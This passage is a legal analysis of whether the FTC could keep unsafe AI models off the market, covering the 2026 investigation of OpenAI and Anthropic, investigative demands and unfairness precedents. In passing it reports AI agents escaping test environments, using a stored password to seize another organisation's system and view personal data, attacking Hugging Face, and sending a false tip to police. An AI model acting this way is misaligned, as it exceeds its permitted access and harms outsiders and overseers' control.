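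In practice, presidential control over the FTC has fairly clearly grown. Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* summarises an article by attorneys at the law firm Wiley, who say this shift makes FTC enforcement more responsive to changes of administration.

The FTC has already acted on a White House request about AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of old FTC orders and for setting aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Five months later, the FTC cited the plan when it set aside the Rytr order, though Ferguson needed little persuading because he had opposed that case from the start. In December 2025, Trump went further and ordered the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models.

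### What White House control adds to the claim

If Trump decided that a model should stay off the market, Ferguson would probably want to help, and Meador would have to consider the risk to his job before voting no. Under the old arrangement, an intelligence chief who predicted what the FTC would do was only guessing about another agency.

The White House could also use this control to tell the commissioners to leave a company alone, even if FTC staff had found something alarming and recommended going to court. Trump has repeatedly argued that slowing AI development would help China. This commission is less likely than an independent one to block a model that the president wants released, so Clayton's "absolutely" should be qualified, because the president would have to agree.

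None of this enlarges the FTC's legal powers, because the president can tell the agency's lawyers how to read Section 5, but judges do not have to accept his reading. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

For decades the FTC used a part of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions to make companies give money back, and lower courts mostly allowed it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this provision did not authorise the payments. The commissioners had all wanted the power, and consumers had received billions of dollars through it, but Congress had not put it in that part of the statute. A president who wanted the FTC to license AI models would face the same problem and have a much shorter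 history of practice to cite.

### Coordination and favouritism

There is a decent case for putting Ferguson on the task force. The FTC knows a lot about misleading advertising but much less about whether an AI agent can escape from a test environment. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have people who can judge that and who may know about attacks that companies have not disclosed. Without coordination, one agency could press a company to withdraw a model while another was relying on it. AI companies would also benefit from getting one set of demands instead of several.

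Supporters of presidential control would add that somebody should be answerable for a decision this large. If the FTC blocked the country's most capable model, the effects would reach well beyond consumer protection. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, but they can vote against a president or the president's party. I find this argument stronger for AI than for routine consumer protection matters such as gym memberships.

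The White House might choose its targets for the wrong reasons. Leading AI companies compete closely, so holding back one company's model for even a few months could greatly benefit the others. Several of their chief executives deal with Trump personally. An FTC that takes direction from the White House could go after a company whose boss had criticised the president and overlook similar conduct by a friend's company. Even if it never did, companies might divert resources from safety to winning political favour.

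Nothing made public shows that politics motivated the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had incidents serious enough to explain it. In another investigation under Ferguson, however, the FTC demanded documents in 2025 from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's social network, X. That August a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed.

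Media Matters could point to articles that the First Amendment plainly protects, but an AI company would often have a harder time challenging the FTC. If the FTC had real evidence that the company's model was dangerous, the company could not defeat the case just by showing that a rival's model was equally bad, because agencies have wide discretion over whom to sue first. The company would need to prove an improper motive, and the best evidence would probably be in conversations between the White House and the FTC that the company's lawyers might never see.

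## How the FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic works

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first known demands for documents two days before Clayton told CNBC that bad findings would keep new models off the market. When he spoke, FTC staff had probably received little in response, and any findings were still a long way off.

### What the FTC has confirmed

The New York Post broke the news of the investigation on 30 September 2026, and the FTC confirmed it that day. The Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) that the agency was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers. A spokesperson declined to say more. The timing was awkward for the White House. Technology leaders had signed the voluntary accord there only a day before, as Ruberry noted in *FTC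 to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (2026).

The Post said the investigation had been under way for months, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says it began in the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. They probably mean the July attack on Hugging Face, the incident that most alarmed the industry. If so, that attack cannot be why the FTC opened the investigation. The original subject may have been something more ordinary, such as privacy or the effect of chatbots on their users, but the FTC has not said.

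Capelouto and Gold also reported that the FTC was investigating METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to them, but may not have confirmed that it included METR. METR may matter more as a source of evidence than as a target. The FTC Act mostly doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, but the FTC can demand information from anyone who may have it.

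On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News and said the subject was possible violations of consumer protection law. Most of the other details come from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi. That person said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The person also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and would later send demands to outside AI organisations.

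The evidence so far supports that source's account. On 26 October Anthropic disclosed its demand in its share offering documents and listed similar subjects. On the same day, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, a spokesperson confirmed in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies.

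OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to The Next Web's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety incidents* (2026). Eight states also sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent out its demands.

No lawsuit, settlement or closure had become public by early December. This is only weak evidence that little was happening, since the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential. It occasionally confirms one that has already attracted a lot of attention, as it did in March 2018 with its investigation of Facebook's handling of personal data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion about 16 months later.

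### From a demand to a vote

The FTC's commissioners must pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands before the agency can force anyone to hand over information. A resolution can cover one company or a whole type of business. In November 2023 the three commissioners then in office, all Democrats, passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI. The FTC has not said which resolution it relied on in 2026, but that one looks broad enough. If the agency used it, Ferguson did not need a new vote to demand documents. He or Meador only had to sign each demand, which the law does not let staff do for them.

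The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law the company may have broken, and list what the company must produce and by when. The company's lawyers then meet FTC staff, usually within two weeks, to negotiate matters like whose emails to search and how far back to go. A 50-page demand gives them a lot to negotiate, but they resolve most disagreements at this stage.

If bargaining fails, the company can petition the FTC to quash or narrow the demand. It normally has 20 days from receiving the demand to do so. Here that period would have ended around 3 November, unless the staff allowed more time. The petition goes to the same commissioners who authorised the demand, and they seldom grant one. It also goes on the public record, so a company about to sell shares might prefer to hand over the documents quietly.

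If a company ignores a demand for information, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order the company to comply, because it cannot punish the company itself. A company that defies the order risks being held in contempt of court. Judges usually side with the agency. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or even to reassure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The agency has to show that it has authority over the subject, that its demand is reasonably clear and that the information is relevant.

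An AI company could object that an accident during internal testing has nothing to do with consumers. That is a reasonable argument against a lawsuit, but it would probably fail against a demand for documents, because the FTC is entitled to find out whether consumers were affected. Anthropic might do better arguing, as Media Matters did successfully, that the investigation is retaliation for its speech. But it would need evidence of that motive, and the FTC can point to incidents that Anthropic itself has disclosed.

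Once the staff have the documents and testimony, they write a memo recommending what to do. The FTC's economists often give their own view. The company's lawyers can usually argue their side to the managers of the consumer protection bureau and then to the commissioners. Senior staff can close most investigations without a vote, but the commissioners must approve any lawsuit or settlement. To issue a complaint, they must have "reason to believe" that the company has broken or is breaking the law.

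That vote is probably the closest thing to the "findings" the CNBC host asked about, but it is only an accusation. The FTC would then have to prove its case, or at least persuade a judge that it was likely to win.

### Why a demand cannot hold up a release

None of the steps before the vote requires a company to stop doing anything. The FTC can use a civil investigative demand only to get documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony. Anthropic could release a new model the day after giving the FTC every safety record for it, or while still arguing about which records to hand over.

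By contrast, a request for information can delay a large merger. If the FTC sends the companies a "second request" for documents, they generally cannot close the deal until 30 days after they comply. But that delay comes from a waiting period Congress wrote into the merger statute, and a court would be unlikely to read one into a law about collecting evidence.

### The 2025 chatbot study

The FTC had already questioned OpenAI about safety a year earlier, using a different power. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Anthropic, to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers.

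The FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it make companies file reports for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. It does not have to suspect any of the companies of breaking the law. The commissioners approved the orders 3-0. The FTC asked the companies, among other things, how they make money from keeping users engaged, how they enforce age limits, and how they test for harm before and after they deploy a chatbot.

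That last question shows the FTC was interested in pre-release testing well before the incidents of 2026. But asking about tests did not give it the right to see the results before a chatbot went on sale, and OpenAI and Google both released several new models after they got the orders.

The FTC does not appear to have published its findings after 15 months, which is not unusual. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. By then, some of the practices it described were out of date. A study of investments in AI companies took only about a year. The FTC may still use the companies' answers about their chatbots in a later case, since a study without a law enforcement purpose can turn up evidence of a violation.

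FTC orders that only require companies to answer questions can still contribute to changes in their products. In October 2025 Character.AI, which had received one of these orders, announced that it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, a central feature. It mentioned questions from regulators among its reasons, though it was also facing lawsuits from parents and bad press. When the orders went out, Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* included a reporter's comment that not much might change unless the FTC pursued a company's specific conduct, which was a little too pessimistic.

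### What Anthropic told its investors

The 2026 investigation could affect a release in the same indirect way. Anthropic has said more about this than OpenAI because it was selling shares to the public, and American securities law requires companies that do so to describe the significant risks to their business. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October, the day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives.

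Anthropic warned in the filing that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models, Curi reported. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, and the warning should not be read as a forecast. The risk section ran to about 94 pages, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

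The warning about design is more relevant, because a company that has to rework a model shortly before launch will probably launch late. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had held off on the first stage of training its next big model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. It told investors that pauses like this could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Anthropic accepted those risks without an order from the FTC, so it might accept them again to get out of an investigation.

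The legal bill alone is unlikely to delay anything at a company this rich. Staff time could matter more. The people who know the most about Anthropic's security incidents are presumably also the people who test its new models, and they cannot easily do that while they are helping lawyers answer a 50-page demand. Executives who expect to testify under oath may also hesitate to approve a release if the files contain a warning from their own safety team. (They may instead encourage the team to write fewer warnings down, which would be a bad result for everyone.)

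Anthropic's disclosures to investors also gave the FTC new material. Almazora reports that the filing described four models that escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. A personal data breach is much closer to the FTC's usual work than most of the summer's incidents.

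The FTC's investigation is meant to make models safer, but it risks discouraging the tests that reveal these problems, which could leave everyone knowing less about the models. Anthropic has suspended some of its cybersecurity tests, apparently because of the incidents themselves. A company that expected every failed test to appear in an FTC complaint would have another reason to run fewer tests. METR might also run fewer, because a long demand for documents could be much harder for it to handle than for OpenAI.

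Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI policy might expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tells IPO investors it could be targeted* (2026). Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The evidence is thin, since OpenAI got a subpoena too and the FTC said people at other companies had to testify. However, Anthropic was the only company the FTC named when confirming demands for testimony, and the FTC did so on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares. Even if the timing was a coincidence, it shows how an agency can put pressure on a company just by confirming its own actions.

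All of this could push a company to settle, even if it thought the FTC would lose in court. It might, for instance, agree to extra testing before each release in return for an end to the investigation. A company in the middle of a share sale has even more reason to accept such an offer because its investors dislike uncertainty.

In this case the investors do not seem to have been very worried. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The banks running the sale had taken up their full option on extra shares. The price might have been higher without the FTC, and investors can misjudge legal risk. But they would probably not have paid that much if they had expected a regulator to keep Anthropic's main products off the market.

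### The November releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that month in *The Epoch Brief* that the model had set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* rated it roughly level with Fable 5.2. The two companies the FTC had subpoenaed therefore released the two strongest public models while the investigation was open.

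There is no public sign that the FTC tried to delay either model. A lawsuit to block such a prominent product would have been hard to miss, but FTC staff may have privately asked for more time or more safeguards. Either company may also have changed its model or toned down its marketing to avoid trouble. Any such pressure did not stop the models from coming out that month.

The releases refute the popular version of Clayton's claim, that an investigation by itself keeps new models off the market. They are much weaker evidence against what he actually agreed to on CNBC, that *findings* of bad practices would do so, because the FTC had announced no findings by November. Its demand to Anthropic was less than four weeks old when Fable 5.2 came out, and its staff had probably not read most of the documents. The releases also don't show that a court would have refused to help the FTC, because the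 agency does not seem to have asked one.

OpenAI kept releasing models after an earlier FTC demand. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent the company a 20-page civil investigative demand about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its first "reasoning" model, o1, that September. The investigation is not known to have led to a public case against OpenAI. The FTC may be more determined in 2026, but OpenAI's lawyers have some grounds for thinking the company can launch products while answering a demand.

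In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a leading model it had planned to launch that autumn. The Associated Press mentioned the delay in its story about the investigation. Reuters' September 2026 story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to the model's poor results in the company's own alignment tests, though the FTC had been investigating for months by then, which may have made OpenAI more cautious.

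## When releasing an unsafe model would be an unfair practice

A demand for documents cannot keep a model off the market, so the FTC would have to accuse the company of breaking the law. If the model is unsafe, the natural accusation is that releasing it is an unfair practice under Section 5. The FTC would not have to show that the company misled people about safety, which is a separate violation and often an easier one to prove. But it would need evidence of what the model does to people, and before release most of that evidence would be predictions.

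### The test, and why Congress wrote it

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), the FTC has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC may use established public policies as evidence, but it can't base its case mainly on them, so it could not call a release unfair mainly because the company had broken the White House accord.

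Congress worded the test strictly because the FTC had used a much looser one. From 1964, the agency considered whether a practice offended public policy or was immoral, as well as whether it injured consumers. In the 1970s it relied heavily on public policy. Howard Beales, a later head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, called this a misuse of its power in a speech that the FTC (2003) published.

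In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban television advertisements aimed at children too young to understand what advertising is, along with advertisements for the most sugary foods aimed at older children. A Washington Post editorial warned that the ban would turn the agency into a "great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which closed the agency for a day, and then passed a law that stopped the FTC from using unfairness to regulate children's advertising.

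That December all five FTC commissioners signed a letter to two senators (FTC, 1980). In it they made consumer injury the main test of unfairness and promised not to rely on immorality alone. Congress wrote the injury test into the statute in 1994. It also barred the FTC from using public policy as a main ground for finding a practice unfair, which the commissioners had still wanted to do in some cases.

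### How likely the injury has to be

Most unfairness cases concern injuries that have already happened. The leading one on product safety is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), about tractors with a fuel tank close to the engine. If a farmer loosened the fuel cap while the tractor was hot, gasoline could shoot out and catch fire. The company knew this, and its manuals told farmers not to take the cap off a hot tractor, but they did not properly explain what might happen.

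The company had made about 1.3 million of these tractors. Over more than 40 years, 12 of them, or fewer than one in 100,000, were known to have injured somebody in this way. The fires killed at least one person and burned 11 others. The FTC still held that the company's silence was unfair, because the injuries were severe and a proper warning was cheap by comparison. The company's eventual warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, or roughly $230,000 for each known victim.

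FTC lawyers could cite that low accident rate as evidence that a product can cause substantial injury even when it is safe for almost everyone who uses it. If a chatbot had 800 million users and each had a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from it in a year, about 800 people would be seriously injured each year.

But in the tractor case, people had already died or suffered burns, so the FTC wasn't predicting harm. It objected to the company's failure to disclose the danger, not to the tractors themselves. It didn't issue an order, because the company had stopped making gasoline tractors and had already warned the owners. The decision is a good precedent for making an AI company disclose a danger, but a weaker one for keeping its model off the market.

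One footnote in the decision is more useful for an unreleased model. The FTC explained that the accident rate is the best measure of risk when people have used a product for decades, but that without such experience it would use the best indirect evidence it could find. For an AI model, that would presumably be the company's own safety tests and the record of the model that the new one replaces.

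The FTC also noted that it could base a case on likely injury, though it seldom did. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, leading to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Judge Ambro's opinion. The FTC blamed Wyndham's poor security. In a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, the court wrote that conduct can be unfair before anyone is injured. It added that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else is the more direct cause.

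An AI company therefore could not escape an unfairness claim merely because a criminal had used its model to hurt people. The Wyndham decision is less helpful on future injury than it sounds, because hotel guests had already lost money and the court did not need to decide whether a forecast alone would have been enough. The court also ruled only that the FTC's case could go ahead, and Wyndham settled a few months later.

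Two years after that, Judge James Donato in California dismissed an unfairness claim that did rest on a forecast of harm. The FTC had accused D-Link, which makes internet routers and cameras, of leaving them easy to hack, but it did not identify anybody who had suffered as a result. Donato dismissed the claim because the FTC had not alleged any substantial injury, WSGR Data Advisor (2017) reported. WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* quotes him as saying the agency had shown "a mere possibility of injury at best". He let the FTC amend the claim, but it never did, and D-Link settled the remaining claims in 2019.

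D-Link does not imply that the FTC must find actual victims before it can act against an unreleased model, though the agency would still need to show more than a possibility of harm. Donato was suspicious because the FTC had identified no victims even though, by its own account, the flaws had existed for years and it had investigated thoroughly before suing. A product with that record may well be fairly safe. The same inference can't be drawn about a model that nobody has been able to use, since it has had no chance to hurt anyone.

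The meaning of "likely" was directly at issue in a case about LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network. In 2016 the FTC held that an unlikely injury could satisfy the test if it would be severe enough. Later that year the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, paused the FTC's order, partly because it doubted that "likely" could include things that are unlikely. The court's reading of the word seems better. It later threw out the order for a different reason, so it never finally decided the point.

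The disagreement matters more for AI than it did for a medical laboratory, because much of the worry about advanced models concerns disasters that are improbable in any given year. The FTC can at least bring a case over such a risk if its position in LabMD was right, but not if the Eleventh Circuit's was, however terrible the disaster would be.

### Whose injuries count

Physical injury and loss of money both count as substantial injury, and so does a small harm to a great many people. According to the FTC's 1980 letter, emotional distress ordinarily does not. The FTC would therefore have a weak case against a chatbot that merely upsets its users, but a stronger one against a chatbot that encourages suicide, if it can prove that the chatbot caused the harm. The letter also singled out sellers who put undue pressure on especially vulnerable people, such as sellers of fake cures to cancer patients.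 FTC lawyers would surely compare that to a chatbot that makes lonely teenagers depend on it.

When an AI agent attacks a stranger's computer, the victim may never have dealt with the AI company. But Congress wrote "consumers" in the statute, not "customers". In 1973 the tobacco company Philip Morris settled an FTC case about giving out free samples of razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The children had not bought anything. Because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's theory.

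A later case, FTC v. Neovi (2010), is better authority. It comes from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Neovi ran a website that let people create and send cheques but did little to verify that they owned the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. Neovi later froze some customers' website accounts for fraud, and those customers had created about 155,000 cheques, worth more than $400 million. The court held that Neovi had itself injured the bank account holders, even though the fraudsters had written the cheques and most of the account holders had never heard of the website.

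If an AI agent emptied strangers' bank accounts, it would be hard to argue under Neovi that they were not injured consumers. It would be harder to show that Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, was one. Courts have sometimes accepted businesses as consumers, but mostly small ones that bought something for their own use. The FTC would do better to look for people whose data the attack exposed. If the attack only took up Hugging Face engineers' time, the company could sue over that itself, and the harm seems to have little to do with consumer protection.

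In *Staying in Our Lane*, Ferguson (2024) told foreign consumer protection officials that they should protect people "in their capacity as consumers" and not in every part of their lives. He argued that a fake video that ruins someone's reputation may do real damage, but is a matter for other laws unless, for instance, it is used to sell something. On that view, the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have been a consumer injury even if it had led detectives to an innocent person.

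(Foreign victims are less of a problem than one might expect. Section 5 covers a practice that hurts people abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. An attack on Australia's Medicare portal could qualify, if the FTC could show that it hurt patients and not just the government.)

### Whether testing counts

The FTC Act applies to practices "in or affecting commerce". Congress added the words "or affecting" in 1975, and in the tractor case the FTC read them as extending its power as far as the Constitution allows. Testing a product that a company means to sell probably affects commerce even if the test stays inside the company, and a test in which an agent breaks into another company's server certainly does.

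An unfairness case against an unreleased model usually lacks an injury, because a model that misbehaves in a sealed test environment has hurt nobody. If the model gets out, as four of Anthropic's models did, it may have hurt somebody, and the FTC could then argue that testing agents without proper barriers is an unfair practice. The public evidence for such a case is weak, since one person's exposed data may not be a "substantial" injury.

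Winning that case might also achieve little of what Clayton promised. A judge who thought a company's tests were dangerous would most likely order the company to test more safely, and the company could then release the model. Similarly, the FTC could object if staff using a model internally let it act as an agent, unchecked, on people outside the company, but that alone would not show that selling the model to the public was unfair.

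### What consumers can avoid, and which benefits to weigh

International Harvester argued that farmers could have avoided the fires by leaving the cap alone. The FTC disagreed, because people can't be expected to take a precaution seriously unless they know what it is for. One farmer had loosened the cap several times a day to stop the tractor from hissing. The same argument would probably fail for an AI company that buried a warning in its terms of service. If the company clearly told customers that its agent sometimes spends money without permission, and gave them a simple way to set a limit, those who ignored the warning would have a much weaker complaint.

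Outsiders cannot protect themselves like this, because they did not choose the model and may not know that it exists. It is harder to show that they are consumers, but if a court accepts that they are, the company will struggle to argue that they could have avoided the harm.

Weighing the benefits is more contentious, because the result depends on how the FTC defines the practice. In the tractor case, the agency compared the harm to burned farmers with the small benefits of keeping quiet about the danger, rather than with everything tractors do for agriculture. The FTC did much the same in a 2014 case against Apple, which let children run up charges for 15 minutes after a parent had typed in a password. The majority considered what consumers gained from Apple's failure to tell parents about those 15 minutes, and did not count the benefits of the iPhone as a whole. A dissenting commissioner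 thought the majority had counted too few of the benefits.

A company defending the practice of "releasing this model" can count everything the model does for its users, so it will nearly always win if the model is popular. If the practice is defined as "releasing this model without a particular safeguard", the company can count only what people gain from leaving the safeguard out. FTC lawyers would prefer the second definition, which also fits Ferguson's views. In *Staying in Our Lane*, he explained why he had supported a case against an anonymous messaging app for tricking teenagers but rejected the idea that such apps were unfair in general. He said it was not the agency's job to ban a whole type of product because officials think it does more harm than good.

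But the second description also leads to a smaller remedy. If the fault is a missing safeguard, the company can add the safeguard and release the model. The delay might be a few weeks if the fix is easy, or very long if nobody knows how to fix the problem.

### Two invented models

To illustrate the test with made-up numbers, suppose that two companies are each about to release a new agent that will have 20 million users in its first year. The benefits below are measured against the best model those users can already use, because a model that is only slightly better than its rivals should not be credited with everything AI can do.

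| Invented figures for the first year | Shopping agent | Hacking-prone agent |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | 200,000 users lose $200 each through mistaken purchases | A 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that costs members of the public $40 billion |
| Average expected harm | $40 million | $40 million |
| Benefits to users | $200 million | $200 million |

If the FTC objects to releasing the shopping agent at all, it loses, because the benefits are five times the harm. But it could object to releasing the agent without a step that makes users confirm each purchase. That step would cost $5 million, including the users' time, and prevent $36 million of the losses, so the harm from leaving it out exceeds the savings. Most users would not have known to guard against the agent's mistakes, and if the company's trials had produced them steadily, the FTC could also show that the injury was likely.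 This is about as clear as an unfairness case gets, and the FTC could bring it before 200,000 people lost their money.

The hacking-prone agent has the same average harm, but the FTC's case against it is much weaker. There is a 99.9% chance that the agent causes no harm, so if "likely" has its ordinary meaning, the FTC loses before the harm is weighed against the benefits. If the FTC's reading in LabMD is right, the agency reaches that step but still loses, because the $40 million average harm is less than the $200 million benefit.

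However, nobody could know that the chance was 1 in 1,000. If it was really 1 in 100, the average harm would be $400 million, twice the benefits. The average harm exceeds the benefits whenever the chance is above 1 in 200, and two competent experts could easily disagree about whether it is. The average may also be the wrong measure. Many people would pay well over $40 million to remove even a small chance of a $40 billion disaster, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

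Congress did not say what to do about any of this. In the tractor case, the FTC said it would give consumers the benefit of the doubt on close questions of safety. But the FTC has to prove its case in court, so real uncertainty about the odds ought to favour the company.

An available safeguard would also help the FTC here. Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the risk from the hacking-prone agent. Leaving it out would be hard to justify whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, so the experts wouldn't need to agree on the exact figure. The FTC would still have to persuade a judge that the disaster was "likely".

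### What Rytr implies

The FTC based its Rytr order, which it later set aside under Ferguson, on a complaint alleging that 24 subscribers had each used the company's AI tool to produce more than 10,000 draft reviews. That volume looks suspicious, but the FTC did not identify any draft that anyone had posted.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, addressed the charge that Rytr had helped its customers deceive people. He argued that a company that sells a tool with lawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will misuse it. Otherwise, he said, the FTC could go after pencil makers. On the unfairness charge, he joined the statement of another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that unfairness requires "proof—not speculation—of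 harm" and that the majority had ignored the time the tool saved honest users.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) made most of this the agency's official position. Ferguson and Meador concluded that the complaint neither showed a likely injury nor properly weighed the benefits. Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, said in the FTC's announcement that it was wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

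It would be very awkward for the same two men to block a model because criminals might use it to write computer viruses. The FTC decided that even its records of what Rytr's customers did with the tool were not enough, and it would have no such records for an unreleased model because the model has no customers.

An agent that breaks into computers unasked can do harm without any customer deciding to cause it, so the comparison with pencils doesn't work very well. If the agent has broken into real systems during testing, the FTC can point to those break-ins, whereas it had to guess what Rytr's customers did with their drafts.

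Many cases would fall between these extremes. A customer might ask an agent to do something lawful, such as find a cheap supplier, and the agent might hack a supplier's website to do it. The AI company could blame the customer's instructions, but this would be unconvincing if its own tests had shown the agent taking such shortcuts. That knowledge would count against the company under the knowledge requirement Ferguson set out for the deception charge. AI companies test their models more than almost anyone else does and publish much of what they find, so they will often have known about such behavior.

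As long as Ferguson and Meador have the only votes, Rytr is probably a better guide to what the FTC will do than most court decisions. But it is not a court decision itself, and a future Commission could reject it.

### Whether the FTC can reach an unreleased model

The FTC's best argument for stopping a release relies on what the company has already done. Suppose a company's last three models all hurt users in the same way, its tests show the new one doing the same, and it plans to release the model without a safeguard its rivals use. The FTC can call this a single continuing practice of releasing models with a known fault. That helps because the U.S. Code lets the agency issue a complaint if a company "has been or is using" an unfair practice, which is awkward to apply to a future release. A court can also act against a company that is about to break the law. The earlier injuries make the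 next one likely in the ordinary sense of the word, so the FTC can avoid the argument over LabMD. *No More Rytr's Block*, published on Mondaq, reads the Rytr order as requiring facts that can prove a likelihood of substantial injury, which leaves room for a case like this.

The company would reply that the new model differs from the old one, since developers retrain their models between versions partly to remove such faults. Testers also try hard to make a model fail, so a failure in testing may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This is a good reply on the facts, and it could win if the tests were artificial enough. It is weaker in principle, because a company that relies on its tests to decide that a model is safe to sell can't easily dismiss the same tests when the results are bad.

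The best argument on the other side is that Congress never clearly gave the FTC this power. When Congress wants an agency to approve products before anyone sells them, it says so, as it did with new drugs, whereas it told the FTC to stop unfair practices. Letting the FTC decide whether the country's most capable AI models may go on sale would read an enormous power into the ban on unfair "acts or practices", which Congress first passed in 1938. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court refused to find a power of great economic importance in vague old language without clear authorisation from Congress. Ferguson made a similar point in his Rytr dissent, writing that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI".

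The law firm Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the reversal in Rytr as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculation about later misuse. A case about an unreleased model will often seem to rest mainly on such speculation, at least to the company's lawyers.

The FTC's answer is that it would be suing one company over one fault, as it has done with many other products, not approving anything. Ferguson accepts in the next sentences of that dissent that ordinary enforcement may incidentally affect some AI. In 2023 the agency accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the settlement banned the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance. But Rite Aid had already been using the system for years, and the FTC could identify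 people who had been harmed.

That answer seems right only for a narrow case. A judge might well accept that a company should not release a model with a specific, well-documented fault that is already hurting people, but would probably reject a theory that every sufficiently powerful model is unfair until its maker proves it safe, because that would be a licensing system. The FTC's case would be weakest against the models that frighten people most, because those are new models with abilities that no earlier model had, and they have no record of past injuries.

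### Whether the test gives the FTC too free a hand

Critics of the unfairness power, including Ferguson, have long complained that businesses cannot tell in advance what it forbids. In *Staying in Our Lane*, he warned against using consumer protection law to punish after the fact whatever an official finds undesirable. He said this could deter companies from building new things and provoke judges into cutting back the FTC's powers.

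The 1994 test has clearly reduced the problem. An agency that has to prove injury and weigh benefits can't ban something just because it is distasteful, as critics thought the FTC was trying to do with sugary cereals. The test works much less well for small chances of disaster. In the invented example, an official who wanted to block the hacking-prone agent could put the odds of disaster at 1 in 100, and one who wanted to allow it could put them at 1 in 1,000. Neither estimate would be obviously false. The White House now controls the FTC so closely that AI companies have reason to worry about which number it would choose.

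The case for a flexible power is that lists of forbidden practices go out of date, which is the reason Congress gave in 1914. AI agents are a good example, since nobody writing such a list even ten years ago would have included software that breaks into other people's computers while doing a harmless task. Unless Congress passes a law about agents, a general ban on unfairness may be the only federal consumer law that covers them.

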